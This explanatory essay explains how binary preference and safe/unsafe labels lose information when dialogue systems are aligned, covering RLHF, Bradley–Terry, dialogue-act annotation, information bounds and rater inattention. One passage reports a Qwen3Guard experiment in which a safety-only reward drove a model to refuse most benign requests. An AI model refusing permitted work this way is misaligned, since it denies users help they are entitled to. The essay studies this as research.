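# Information loss in coarse-grained feedback for aligning dialogue systems

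## What a dialogue contains and what alignment feedback records

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, such as a phone service that books train tickets or a general assistant like ChatGPT. Developers align it by training it to give replies that help users and avoid harm. Much of that training uses coarse feedback, in which a person or another model judges a whole reply or conversation by picking one of a few values, without giving a reason. One kind is an overall preference label, which records which of two replies a rater prefers, all things considered. Another is a binary safety label, which only marks a prompt, reply or conversation as safe or unsafe.

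A conversation contains far more information than its feedback label. Someone asked for something, some facts came up and others did not, and the last reply answered, warned, or asked a further question. Information loss in coarse feedback is the part of this content that the label leaves out. Dialogue researchers have had ways to record this content since the 1970s, but researchers on preference learning seldom cite them.

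### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The standard alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences between replies and use them to fit a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, they score the language model's replies with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert writes that, within this process, RLHF is used mostly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Whether an assistant should have asked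 one more question before answering usually falls in this hard-to-quantify category.

In the second step, a rater reads a conversation and compares two candidate replies to its last message. Raters are often asked to record more than which reply is better. Lambert, in the book's chapter on preference data, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie from early work at Anthropic. Anthropic's interface also had room for notes on the conversation. But developers reduced even the eight-point answers to a binary signal before training the reward model, and this is still the usual practice, so some information is lost after the rater has supplied it.

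Raters normally judge only the reply to the final message, so a mistake in an earlier turn gets no label of its own. The label "chosen" means only that the rater judged a reply better than the alternative, and both replies can be wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, then

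P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two replies have equal scores, A wins with probability 0.5. This rises to about 0.73 if A leads by one point and about 0.95 if it leads by three. The formula above comes from a simpler one in which each reply has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)); substituting p = exp(r) gives the version used here. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes no probability. A reward model therefore cannot learn from comparisons alone where "good enough" begins, because comparing two excellent replies can produce the same record as comparing two dangerous ones.

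Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable, by lowering the average loss across comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the reply the rater chose. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.31 when P is 0.73 and about 1.31 when P is 0.27.

This loss has no term for the rater's reasons. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert lists what the single number combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, with a score that represents whatever aspects of the replies the rater used. The labels can still be useful, because the reward model receives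 the full text of both replies, and thousands of comparisons may together show which features raters reward. But the model has to infer those features, because the labels don't name them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by using the relationship between a reward function and the system that is optimal under it, as *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) explains. Developers use that relationship to rewrite the Bradley–Terry probability in terms of the dialogue system's own output probabilities, then train the system directly on the same comparisons. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) gives the derivation.

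### Safety labels and the classifiers that learn from them

Annotators give a safety label to one item at a time, so the label does set a threshold between safe and unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta built from such labels. The researchers took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team, the staff who try to provoke harmful output, then marked each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a risk category. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model. The classifier takes in a conversation and a list of forbidden categories and writes "safe" or "unsafe" on its first line. If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated. The probability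 of the first word also serves as a score.

All the extra detail here sits on the unsafe side. A reply that passes gets one word.

Later classifiers have mostly kept this format. *CompanionSafe* (2026) presents one for AI companions that takes the dialogue so far, labels the latest reply safe or unsafe, and assigns unsafe replies one of 13 categories. *TRACE* (2026) describes a few classifiers that provide more detail, such as Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which also outputs an explanation of its verdict. Researchers can lose the detail in richer labels when they compare systems. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, maps the differing label sets of competing systems onto SAFE and UNSAFE to compute the same measures for all of them.

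The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third value to binary safety labels, on the grounds that binary labels mean different things under different safety policies. The team trained pairs of classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one of each pair was stricter, and labelled the items on which they disagreed "controversial". This label shows that an item is near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but not why.

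In the same report, the Qwen Team used a safety verdict as the training signal for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise. When the model replied without visible reasoning, its safety rate, as measured by a separate classifier, WildGuard, rose from 64.7% to 100%, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of those refusals were presumably right, since the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. But if the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign requests. The reward was the same for a safe answer and a safe refusal. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%. WildGuard still rated 98.1% of replies safe, but a second judge, a large Qwen model, rated 86.5% safe, down from 99.7%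 under the simple reward.

Some developers combine both kinds of label. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate "cost model" for harm, which learns from both harmlessness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a comparison between two harmless replies forces the cost model to assign one of them a higher cost. The comparisons also greatly outnumber the labels, since k replies yield k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons. The 2025 paper therefore trains its own cost model by binary classification alone, which restores the threshold between safe and unsafe but gives up any ordering among the replies that pass.

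### Acts, slots and dialogue state

Each utterance in a conversation does something, such as ask, inform, confirm, warn or thank. Researchers call this a dialogue act. The international standard for annotating dialogue acts, ISO 24617-2, dates from 2012 and is now in its second edition (ISO, 2020). *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard's definition: a dialogue act is a communicative activity of a participant with a communicative function and a semantic content. The content is what the utterance is about. The function, such as Question, Inform or Apology, specifies how that content changes what the listener knows once they understand the utterance.

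One utterance can have several functions at once. In an example from Bunt and colleagues, Anne asks Henry to take the meeting through some slides, and Henry replies, "Ehm... sure, just ordering my notes." He accepts the turn, stalls for time, accepts the request, and explains why he isn't carrying it out yet. To separate such functions, the first edition sorts acts into nine dimensions. One covers the task, and the others cover feedback on whether the speakers are understanding each other, turn-taking, timing, the structure of the conversation, corrections, and social obligations such as greeting and apologising. An annotator attaches functions to the shortest stretch of speech or text that carries them, which may be less than a sentence. Qualifiers can mark an act as uncertain, conditional or accompanied by a sentiment.

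A scheme with 56 functions is only useful if people apply it consistently. Bunt and colleagues report an experiment that measured agreement between annotators using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For functions in the task dimension, kappa was 0.47, or 0.71 after allowing for closely related labels (a Confirm is a kind of Answer). Agreement on feedback acts was lower, at just under 0.6 with the same allowance. These values are decent for such a detailed scheme, but they leave plenty of room for disagreement about individual utterances.

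The standard's list of functions also omits warnings and referrals to a doctor or pharmacist, which matter for safety. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2020), in *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition*, describe how the second edition lets users add acts for a particular application, such as bids and counter-bids in negotiation. They note that doctors often reassure or encourage patients, and they leave open whether such acts deserve their own dimension.

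Acts carry content, usually in the form of slots in systems built for a task. A slot is a named piece of information that the task needs, with a value. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system. To book a flight, the system needs an origin, a destination and a date, and it asks questions until it has them. UFAL, a research institute at Charles University in Prague, writes the act and slot together. For example, request(food) means asking what food a restaurant serves, and inform(food="Italian") means saying that one wants Italian food.

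The dialogue state consists of the slots and values established so far. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for a cheaper restaurant and then, in a second message, for Thai food somewhere downtown. The state now holds all three constraints, including the price, which the user didn't repeat. The dialogue policy uses the state to choose the next act, which may be to answer, ask for a missing value, or confirm a doubtful one.

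A chatbot built on a large language model typically has no such table. It writes the next reply from the text so far. An analyst can still describe its replies in these terms, because they perform acts and whether they are right depends on facts that the user has or hasn't supplied. But Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, observe that translating a message into an act often discards salient information. In one of their examples, a system asks whether a traveller is flying economy and gets the answer "sadly". The software sets the slot economy_class to true but doesn't record the regret.

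### Counting information in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a common unit for content and labels. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits (answers to ideal yes-or-no questions) needed to state its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value x. The mutual information between X and a second quantity Y is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces, on average, the uncertainty about X: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known.

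Suppose a pharmacist needs to know in which of four equally likely time bands a child took their last dose. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. She asks the parent whether it was in the two earlier bands or the two later ones. A reliable answer leaves two bands, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the band and the answer is 1 bit. If the parent misremembers one time in four, the answer still picks one of the two pairs, but its mutual information with the true band falls to about 0.19 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.81 bits of entropy in an error that occurs a quarter of the time.

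These measures do not weight information by importance, so a bit about the layout of a reply counts the same as a bit about a drug interaction.

### The pharmacy example

In an invented example, a parent asks a pharmacy's online assistant how much of a fever medicine to give a child. The right reply depends on four slots.

| Slot | Possible values | Has the parent supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Child's weight band | 8 | Yes |
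| Another medicine with the same ingredient | 2 (yes or no) | No |
| Hours since last dose | 4 bands | No |
| Product strength | 4 | Yes |

The four slots allow 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. If all were equally likely, the slots would have an entropy of 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 bits, compared with at most one bit for a two-valued label. Real customers are less evenly spread, so the true entropy would be lower. The assistant's next act is to ask, inform, warn or refer. The ISO scheme includes asking and informing, while warning and referring would be additions for this application.

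A rater receives two candidate replies. Reply A is a curt question about when the child had the last dose, or request(hours_since_last_dose) in the notation above. In reply B, the assistant sympathises with the parent, hopes the child feels better soon, and gives a dose for the child's weight and the product's strength. It does not ask whether the child is taking anything else with the same ingredient, which could add up to an overdose. Reply A also leaves out this question, but it gives no dose, so the assistant can still ask in its next message.

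The rater prefers B, perhaps for its warmth, or perhaps because the rater wanted an answer and got one. Either way, the stored record is the same, and training the reward model on it raises B's score relative to A's. Both replies would be labeled safe, since none of the six risk categories in Llama Guard's taxonomy covers medical advice that leaves out a question. A system that received a reward of 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one would therefore get the same reward for A and B.

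## How much information a preference or safety label can carry

The rater in the pharmacy example could record only "A" or "B", so the label carries at most one bit of information, however closely the rater read the replies. The same limit applies to a safe/unsafe label, which also has two possible values.

### The one-bit ceiling

Let Z be the content that developers want to learn about, such as the facts a correct answer depends on, and let Y be the label. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the number of bits by which knowing the content reduces uncertainty about the label:

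I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y). A label with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits, which it reaches when all values are equally likely. With two values, the maximum is one bit.

Many labels carry less than one bit. If 5% of the replies in a dataset are unsafe, a safe/unsafe label has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and at 1% it has 0.08. Finer scales raise the limit slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many values. The eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work allows up to 3 bits, but only one if developers reduce the answers to a binary signal. The same limit applies to picking the best of several candidates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs adds at most three bits about the test that decided the choice. Written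 feedback can carry far more. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives an upper limit of about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10.

In the pharmacy example, the four slots have 8 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, and the assistant's next act has four options, which makes 1,024 combinations in total. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. (The true figure is lower, partly because the right act depends on the slots.) Even a perfect two-valued label would leave at least 9 of the 10 bits unknown on average. The label on replies A and B probably gives much less information than a perfect one would. If the rater would have preferred B regardless of the time since the last dose, the label gives no information about that slot.

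### Why later training cannot restore the lost detail

A result called the data-processing inequality extends the limit to everything that developers compute from a label. Suppose W is the output of some later step, and W depends on the content Z only through the label Y. Then

I(Z;W) ≤ I(Z;Y).

Anyone who holds the label could carry out the later step themselves, so its output cannot tell them anything new about the content. The proof splits the information that Y and W jointly carry about Z in two ways:

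I(Z;Y) + I(Z;W|Y) = I(Z;W) + I(Z;Y|W).

The second term on the left is zero, because W adds no information once Y is known. The last term on the right is zero or more, which gives the inequality.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models how an AI system learns from human choices. A designer has a true reward function and sends the system a message about it, such as a dataset of choices, and the system constructs its own reward function from that message. If the message is k bits long, the learned reward function has at most k bits of mutual information with the true one. So 100,000 binary comparisons convey at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) about what the designer wants.

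A reward model's scores contain no more information about the raters' wishes than the labels and the model's other inputs do, even though each score may be stored in 16 bits, many more than a label needs. The same limit applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

A reward model also receives the text of both replies, and it usually starts as a language model whose training data covered medicines. The inequality still applies for any given set of these inputs, so training can extract from the label only what the label adds to them. A better loss function or a longer training run cannot recover the missing detail from the same label, but developers can get it from another source, for instance by asking a pharmacist to check the reply.

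### Rater error

Rater mistakes lower the amount further. If both label values are equally common and the rater is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else, the label carries 1 − H(e) bits about the correct answer, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e). For a rater who is wrong 30% of the time, that is about 0.12 bits. This error rate isn't extreme, since under the Bradley–Terry formula raters pick the lower-scoring reply 27% of the time when the scores differ by one point.

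| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits per label | Fewest labels that could supply 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 85 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 345 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The counts in the last column are best cases, in which every label addresses something that the others do not.

Independent errors mostly cancel out in a majority vote. If each of 25 raters is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. Errors that raters share don't cancel, and there is some evidence that real errors lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings and finds that raters' inconsistency is systematic. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

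### Why a little information per label may be enough

RLHF is a standard method that produces assistants people want to use, even though each label carries at most one bit. Developers collect many thousands of labels, and the labels don't need to convey the conversation because the reward model already has the text.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model in which a pretrained language model turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, or features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The labels help set the weights, while the features come from the text.

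The 10 bits in the pharmacy example describe one customer's situation. A reward model needs a general rule that covers all 1,024 combinations, such as "ask about other medicines before giving a dose", so it doesn't have to learn those 10 bits from a label. If the pretrained model already represents whether a reply asks that question, a modest number of labels might be enough to teach the rule.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics shows that a model can learn a lot from a few bits of feedback. In each attempt at a problem, called an episode, the model gets a reward if its answer is correct. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* assumes one bit per episode, which gives 320,000 bits for a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By comparison, Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for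 Frontier Models* estimates that a model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, so a 1,000-token passage would supply about 3,000 bits.

Small amounts of information can still produce large gains. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88%, so some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates signal from noise well because features that affect success consistently correlate with the reward, while irrelevant ones cancel out over repeated attempts.

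*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the reward gives very few bits, but that all of them concern the task. They are enough when the pretrained model is already close to the desired behaviour, but not enough to teach it a language from scratch. This plausibly explains why RL works in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, which preference labels don't guarantee. The pharmacy rater's one bit, for example, may reflect only warmth.

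The amount of information a reward carries also depends on how often the model succeeds, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in *bits per sample*. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the reward has an entropy of about 0.01 bits. The reward also carries almost no information when a safety classifier passes nearly every reply, because it is then almost constant. This happened after the Qwen Team's training with a simple safety reward.

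### How many comparisons alignment would need

Whether the total is enough depends on how many bits the task requires. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) relates this requirement to differences in memory between two agents watching the same events. The agent with less memory lumps together histories that the other can tell apart. If the AI system distinguishes |Q_A| classes of history and the human distinguishes |Q_H|, and all classes are about equally common, the AI system must send at least log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_H| bits per step to convey what it intends. At lower rates, some distinctions are lost whatever code the agents use. In one small simulation with 781 and 289 classes, the threshold was 1.4 bits per step, and errors fell sharply near that rate.

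Nixon then applies the idea to RLHF. A binary comparison conveys at most one bit, and Nixon puts a graded one at about 1–2 bits after allowing for human noise, while calling this range a modelling assumption. The predicted number of comparisons is

N ≥ (log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_H|)/2 + Ω(log(1/ε)),

where ε is the error that developers will tolerate and the Ω term grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε). The requirement therefore rises in a straight line with the gap in capacity, measured in bits, and slowly with the accuracy wanted. Nixon acknowledges that nobody knows the class counts for real language models, so the formula gives no actual number of comparisons.

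There are other reasons not to rely on the formula. Its first term is small. Even if the AI system distinguished a million times as many classes as the human, that term would come to only ten comparisons. The underlying theorem is about messages from the more capable agent to the less capable one, whereas preference labels go from the human to the model. The formula also counts distinctions that make no difference to what anyone should do, and it assumes that all classes are equally common. In the same simulation, the class counts alone give 1.43 bits per step, but a calculation that allowed for how often each class came up gave 0.29 under random behaviour and 0.08 under nearly optimal behaviour.

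### What many labels can recover

The number of bits that labels carry doesn't show whether they depend on the right things. A detail that one label omits can sometimes be recovered from many labels together, but no number of labels will recover a detail they never depend on.

A small model shows the difference. Suppose that a reply's true reward is

r = w₁ × warmth + w₂ × check,

where warmth is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a curt one, and check is 1 if the reply asks about other medicines and 0 if it doesn't. Let the true weights be w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and suppose that raters respond to both features as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. When two replies differ only in warmth, the warm one wins 73% of the time. When they differ only in the check, the one with the check wins 88% of the time.

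Developers can work out how much each feature counted from these win rates alone, even though none of the raters gave a reason. The two weights are the natural logarithms of 0.73/0.27 and 0.88/0.12, which are about 1 and 2. With a thousand labels of each kind, the estimates would usually be within about 0.15 and 0.2 of the true values, respectively.

This only works if the comparisons vary. Suppose every pair compared a warm reply without the check to a curt reply with it. We could then learn only that w₁ − w₂ = −1 from the win rate, and weights of 0 and 1, or 3 and 4, would fit just as well as the true ones. Liu, Shi and Sun make the general point that comparisons can identify only those directions in the weights that affect differences in reward. The pharmacy replies have the same problem. Neither A nor B asks about other medicines, so we can't learn from the choice between them how much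 that question matters, even if the rater is a pharmacist.

Developers can get more information from preference labels by choosing which pairs of responses to compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that random pairs are often redundant or uninformative, and that selecting pairs by how much information they are expected to provide gives better results with substantially fewer labels.

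In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what an unlimited number of comparisons would reveal. They study simplified environments in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each move. If raters compare every possible stretch of behaviour, including single moves, and err as Bradley–Terry predicts, their choices determine the reward of every move that can occur. Error-free raters would reveal less, because their choices would show only which option is better, while the error rates of noisy raters also show by how much. The result depends heavily on the errors having exactly the Bradley–Terry form.

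Comparisons of complete sequences determine the reward function less precisely, because reward can shift between earlier and later moves without changing which sequence is preferred. In dialogue, a rating of a whole conversation may not show whether the question in the second turn or the correct dose in the fourth earned it. Such ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues judge it by whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Similarly, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of raters as identifiable if unlimited, exhaustive preferences from it are enough to find a reward function that produces the same optimal behaviour as the one behind those preferences.

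Comparisons alone may not be enough to identify more complex reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that estimate both an average reward and how much it varies, to allow for disagreement among raters. It proves that preferences alone do not identify such a model, but that adding two reference points, or anchors, does. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead proposes a robust way to choose what to do when several reward functions may fit the feedback.

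### What no number of labels can recover

Suppose the pharmacy raters do not notice whether a reply asks about other medicines. When two replies differ only in that check, the raters split evenly between them, whether the true weight w₂ is 2, 0 or −2. Each label has a full bit of entropy but no information about w₂. As labels accumulate, the reward model's estimate of w₂ converges to zero, even if the true weight is not zero. The estimate would usually be within 0.13 of zero after a thousand labels and within 0.004 after a million.

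The result is nearly as bad when only a few raters notice the check. If one rater in ten gives the check its full weight of 2 and the rest choose at random, the reply with the check wins 54% of the time. About 700 labels would show that the check matters to someone. But the fitted weight would be only 0.15, so the reward model would score a warm reply without the check above a curt reply with it, the reverse of the true order. Developers could correct the weight if they knew what share of raters had noticed the check, but they can't determine that from the labels.

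*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of choosing one reply over another as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in reward that a rater would see after full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives it, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Raters can split evenly because the replies are about equally good (Δ is near zero) or because the difference is hard to notice (β is near zero). The Bradley–Terry formula treats both as a small difference in reward. Determining which reply a difference of size δ favours takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels, so cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the labels needed by a hundred, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

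Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about each pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that gap is easy to see. A reward model that fits one score to each reply then ranks B above A because of B's wide margin over C.

Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and habit, because for any reward function, some set of habits would reproduce the data exactly. The proof makes the very permissive assumption that the habit can differ for every pair of replies. Developers who can rule out some habits, for instance by randomising the order of the replies, are better able to separate the three.

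Xing's evidence from real raters comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the replies of two chatbots. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. These sums deviated from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention would produce such deviations, but so would differences in voters' tastes, so the votes can't identify the cause. The cause matters to developers because better-chosen pairs can help with varied tastes, but Xing argues that they cannot make up for raters' continued inattention.

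## What preference training does to questions, checks and acknowledgements

If raters overlook or undervalue questions, a system that learns from their choices should ask fewer of them. Researchers can look for this by counting dialogue acts in trained systems' replies. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports an early count for models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. It studies grounding, the linguists' term for the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other.

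### The 2023 count

The researchers counted three acts. A clarification checks what an earlier remark meant, as when a student describes being "leader" of the class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information about an earlier remark. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding, and the researchers counted it only when the message had no other purpose.

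The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three datasets, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write that person's next message. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the model's message and the human's actual one. Its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no missed or false labels.

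Shaikh and colleagues used two measures. The base rate is the percentage of messages that contain an act. Cohen's kappa usually measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, but here it measures agreement between the model and the person on when to perform an act. A model that asked a question at every turn would have a very high base rate and a kappa of zero.

| Act (% of messages, people / GPT-3.5) | Emotional support | English lessons | Charity appeals |
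|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0 |

The paper's main finding is that model messages were 77.5% less likely than human ones to contain these acts. The gap varies and almost disappears for teachers' follow-up questions. Agreement between models and humans, measured by kappa, averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. To measure how much people disagree with each other, the researchers also had pairs of therapists or counsellors write the next message in 50 of the support conversations. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, although the last figure is based on only four cases.

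The definition of an acknowledgement probably widens the gap, because "I understand how you feel" doesn't count if the chatbot follows it with three paragraphs of advice.

GPT-3.5 asked more questions when told to. With a prompt that requested all three acts, its follow-up rate in the support conversations rose from 11% to 42%, 1.5 times the human rate. Kappa for follow-ups doubled to 0.26, but agreement on clarifications was slightly worse than chance.

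### Imitation and preference training compared

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example conversations and then with DPO on preference data. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and reran the emotional-support test on every version. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no trend during imitation but fell during DPO. The correlation between training step and kappa during DPO was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

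These correlations concern where the acts occur, and the changes in how often they occur are more mixed. Between the two stages, follow-ups fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. The paper reports a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. Kappa fell by about 40% on average after either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Follow-ups became rarer under both methods, while clarifications became slightly rarer after DPO and slightly more common after PPO. The evidence is good that preference training reduced follow-up questions and moved all three acts away from the places where people use them, but it doesn't show that preference training made all three rarer.

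The choice of starting version also introduces a small selection bias. The researchers began DPO from the imitation version with the highest kappa of the ten. Because the scores are noisy, the highest was partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway. But this effect would more naturally produce one early drop than a steady fall.

The preference data itself discouraged questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count every kind of question, even a closing offer of more help. AMULET, a later method, instead compares chosen and rejected replies by dialogue act.

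### Why an answer can beat a useful question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters may favour a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question because they normally judge each reply before anyone has responded to it.

In the pharmacy example, the rater can see at once that reply B is warm and contains a dose. Reply A asks about the last dose, and its benefit depends on what the parent says next and how the assistant uses the answer. The rater has to imagine both. The rater can already see A's drawback, which is that the parent must write again, but can't see the overdose that B might cause. So the rater picks B, and training then favours similar replies.

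Suppose that a dose given immediately is right for 60% of parents and a dose given after a clarifying question is right for 95%. If we subtract 5 percentage points for the extra turn, asking the question is worth 0.90 and answering immediately is worth 0.60. But a rater who gives credit only for doses already on the screen would score the question at zero.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the value of a reply in this forward-looking way:

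value(m) = E[R(whole conversation) | history, m],

where m is the reply, R scores the finished conversation against the user's goal, and E averages over the ways the conversation might continue. They give an example in which a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code straight away but also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asks about such choices first. A model judging helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result, the question came out far ahead.

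### Later comparisons with human conversation

Real chat logs give a more complicated picture than the 2023 simulation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, which both used OpenAI models. Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. However, people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about bookings, also clarified in only 2% of turns. The tasks differ, but this is a reason not to treat the threefold gap between users and models as a difference between human and artificial assistants.

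Other differences are larger. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and in 3% with the human assistants. The models also produced too many acknowledgements, the reverse of the 2023 result, but the definition had changed to include an "I understand" at the start of a long reply.

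The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages. Some can't be answered sensibly until the model asks a question, such as one that reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart". Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no question and to 2% of the messages that needed one.

In casual conversation, models may ask more questions than people do. In *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (Maitra, French and von der Wense, 2025), two models continued transcripts of telephone calls between strangers. Yes–no questions made up 18% of the human turns, 27% of Llama 2's and 29% of Mistral's. The models also stated more opinions. The paper's text reports that the models gave fewer brief acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", but its table lists 12% for people, 14% for Llama 2 and 12% for Mistral. Llama 2 had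 gone through RLHF and the Mistral model apparently had not, yet they asked yes–no questions at similar rates. This is weak evidence about training, because the models differ in other ways. The sample may also be small, since all four of Mistral's percentages are multiples of one seventeenth.

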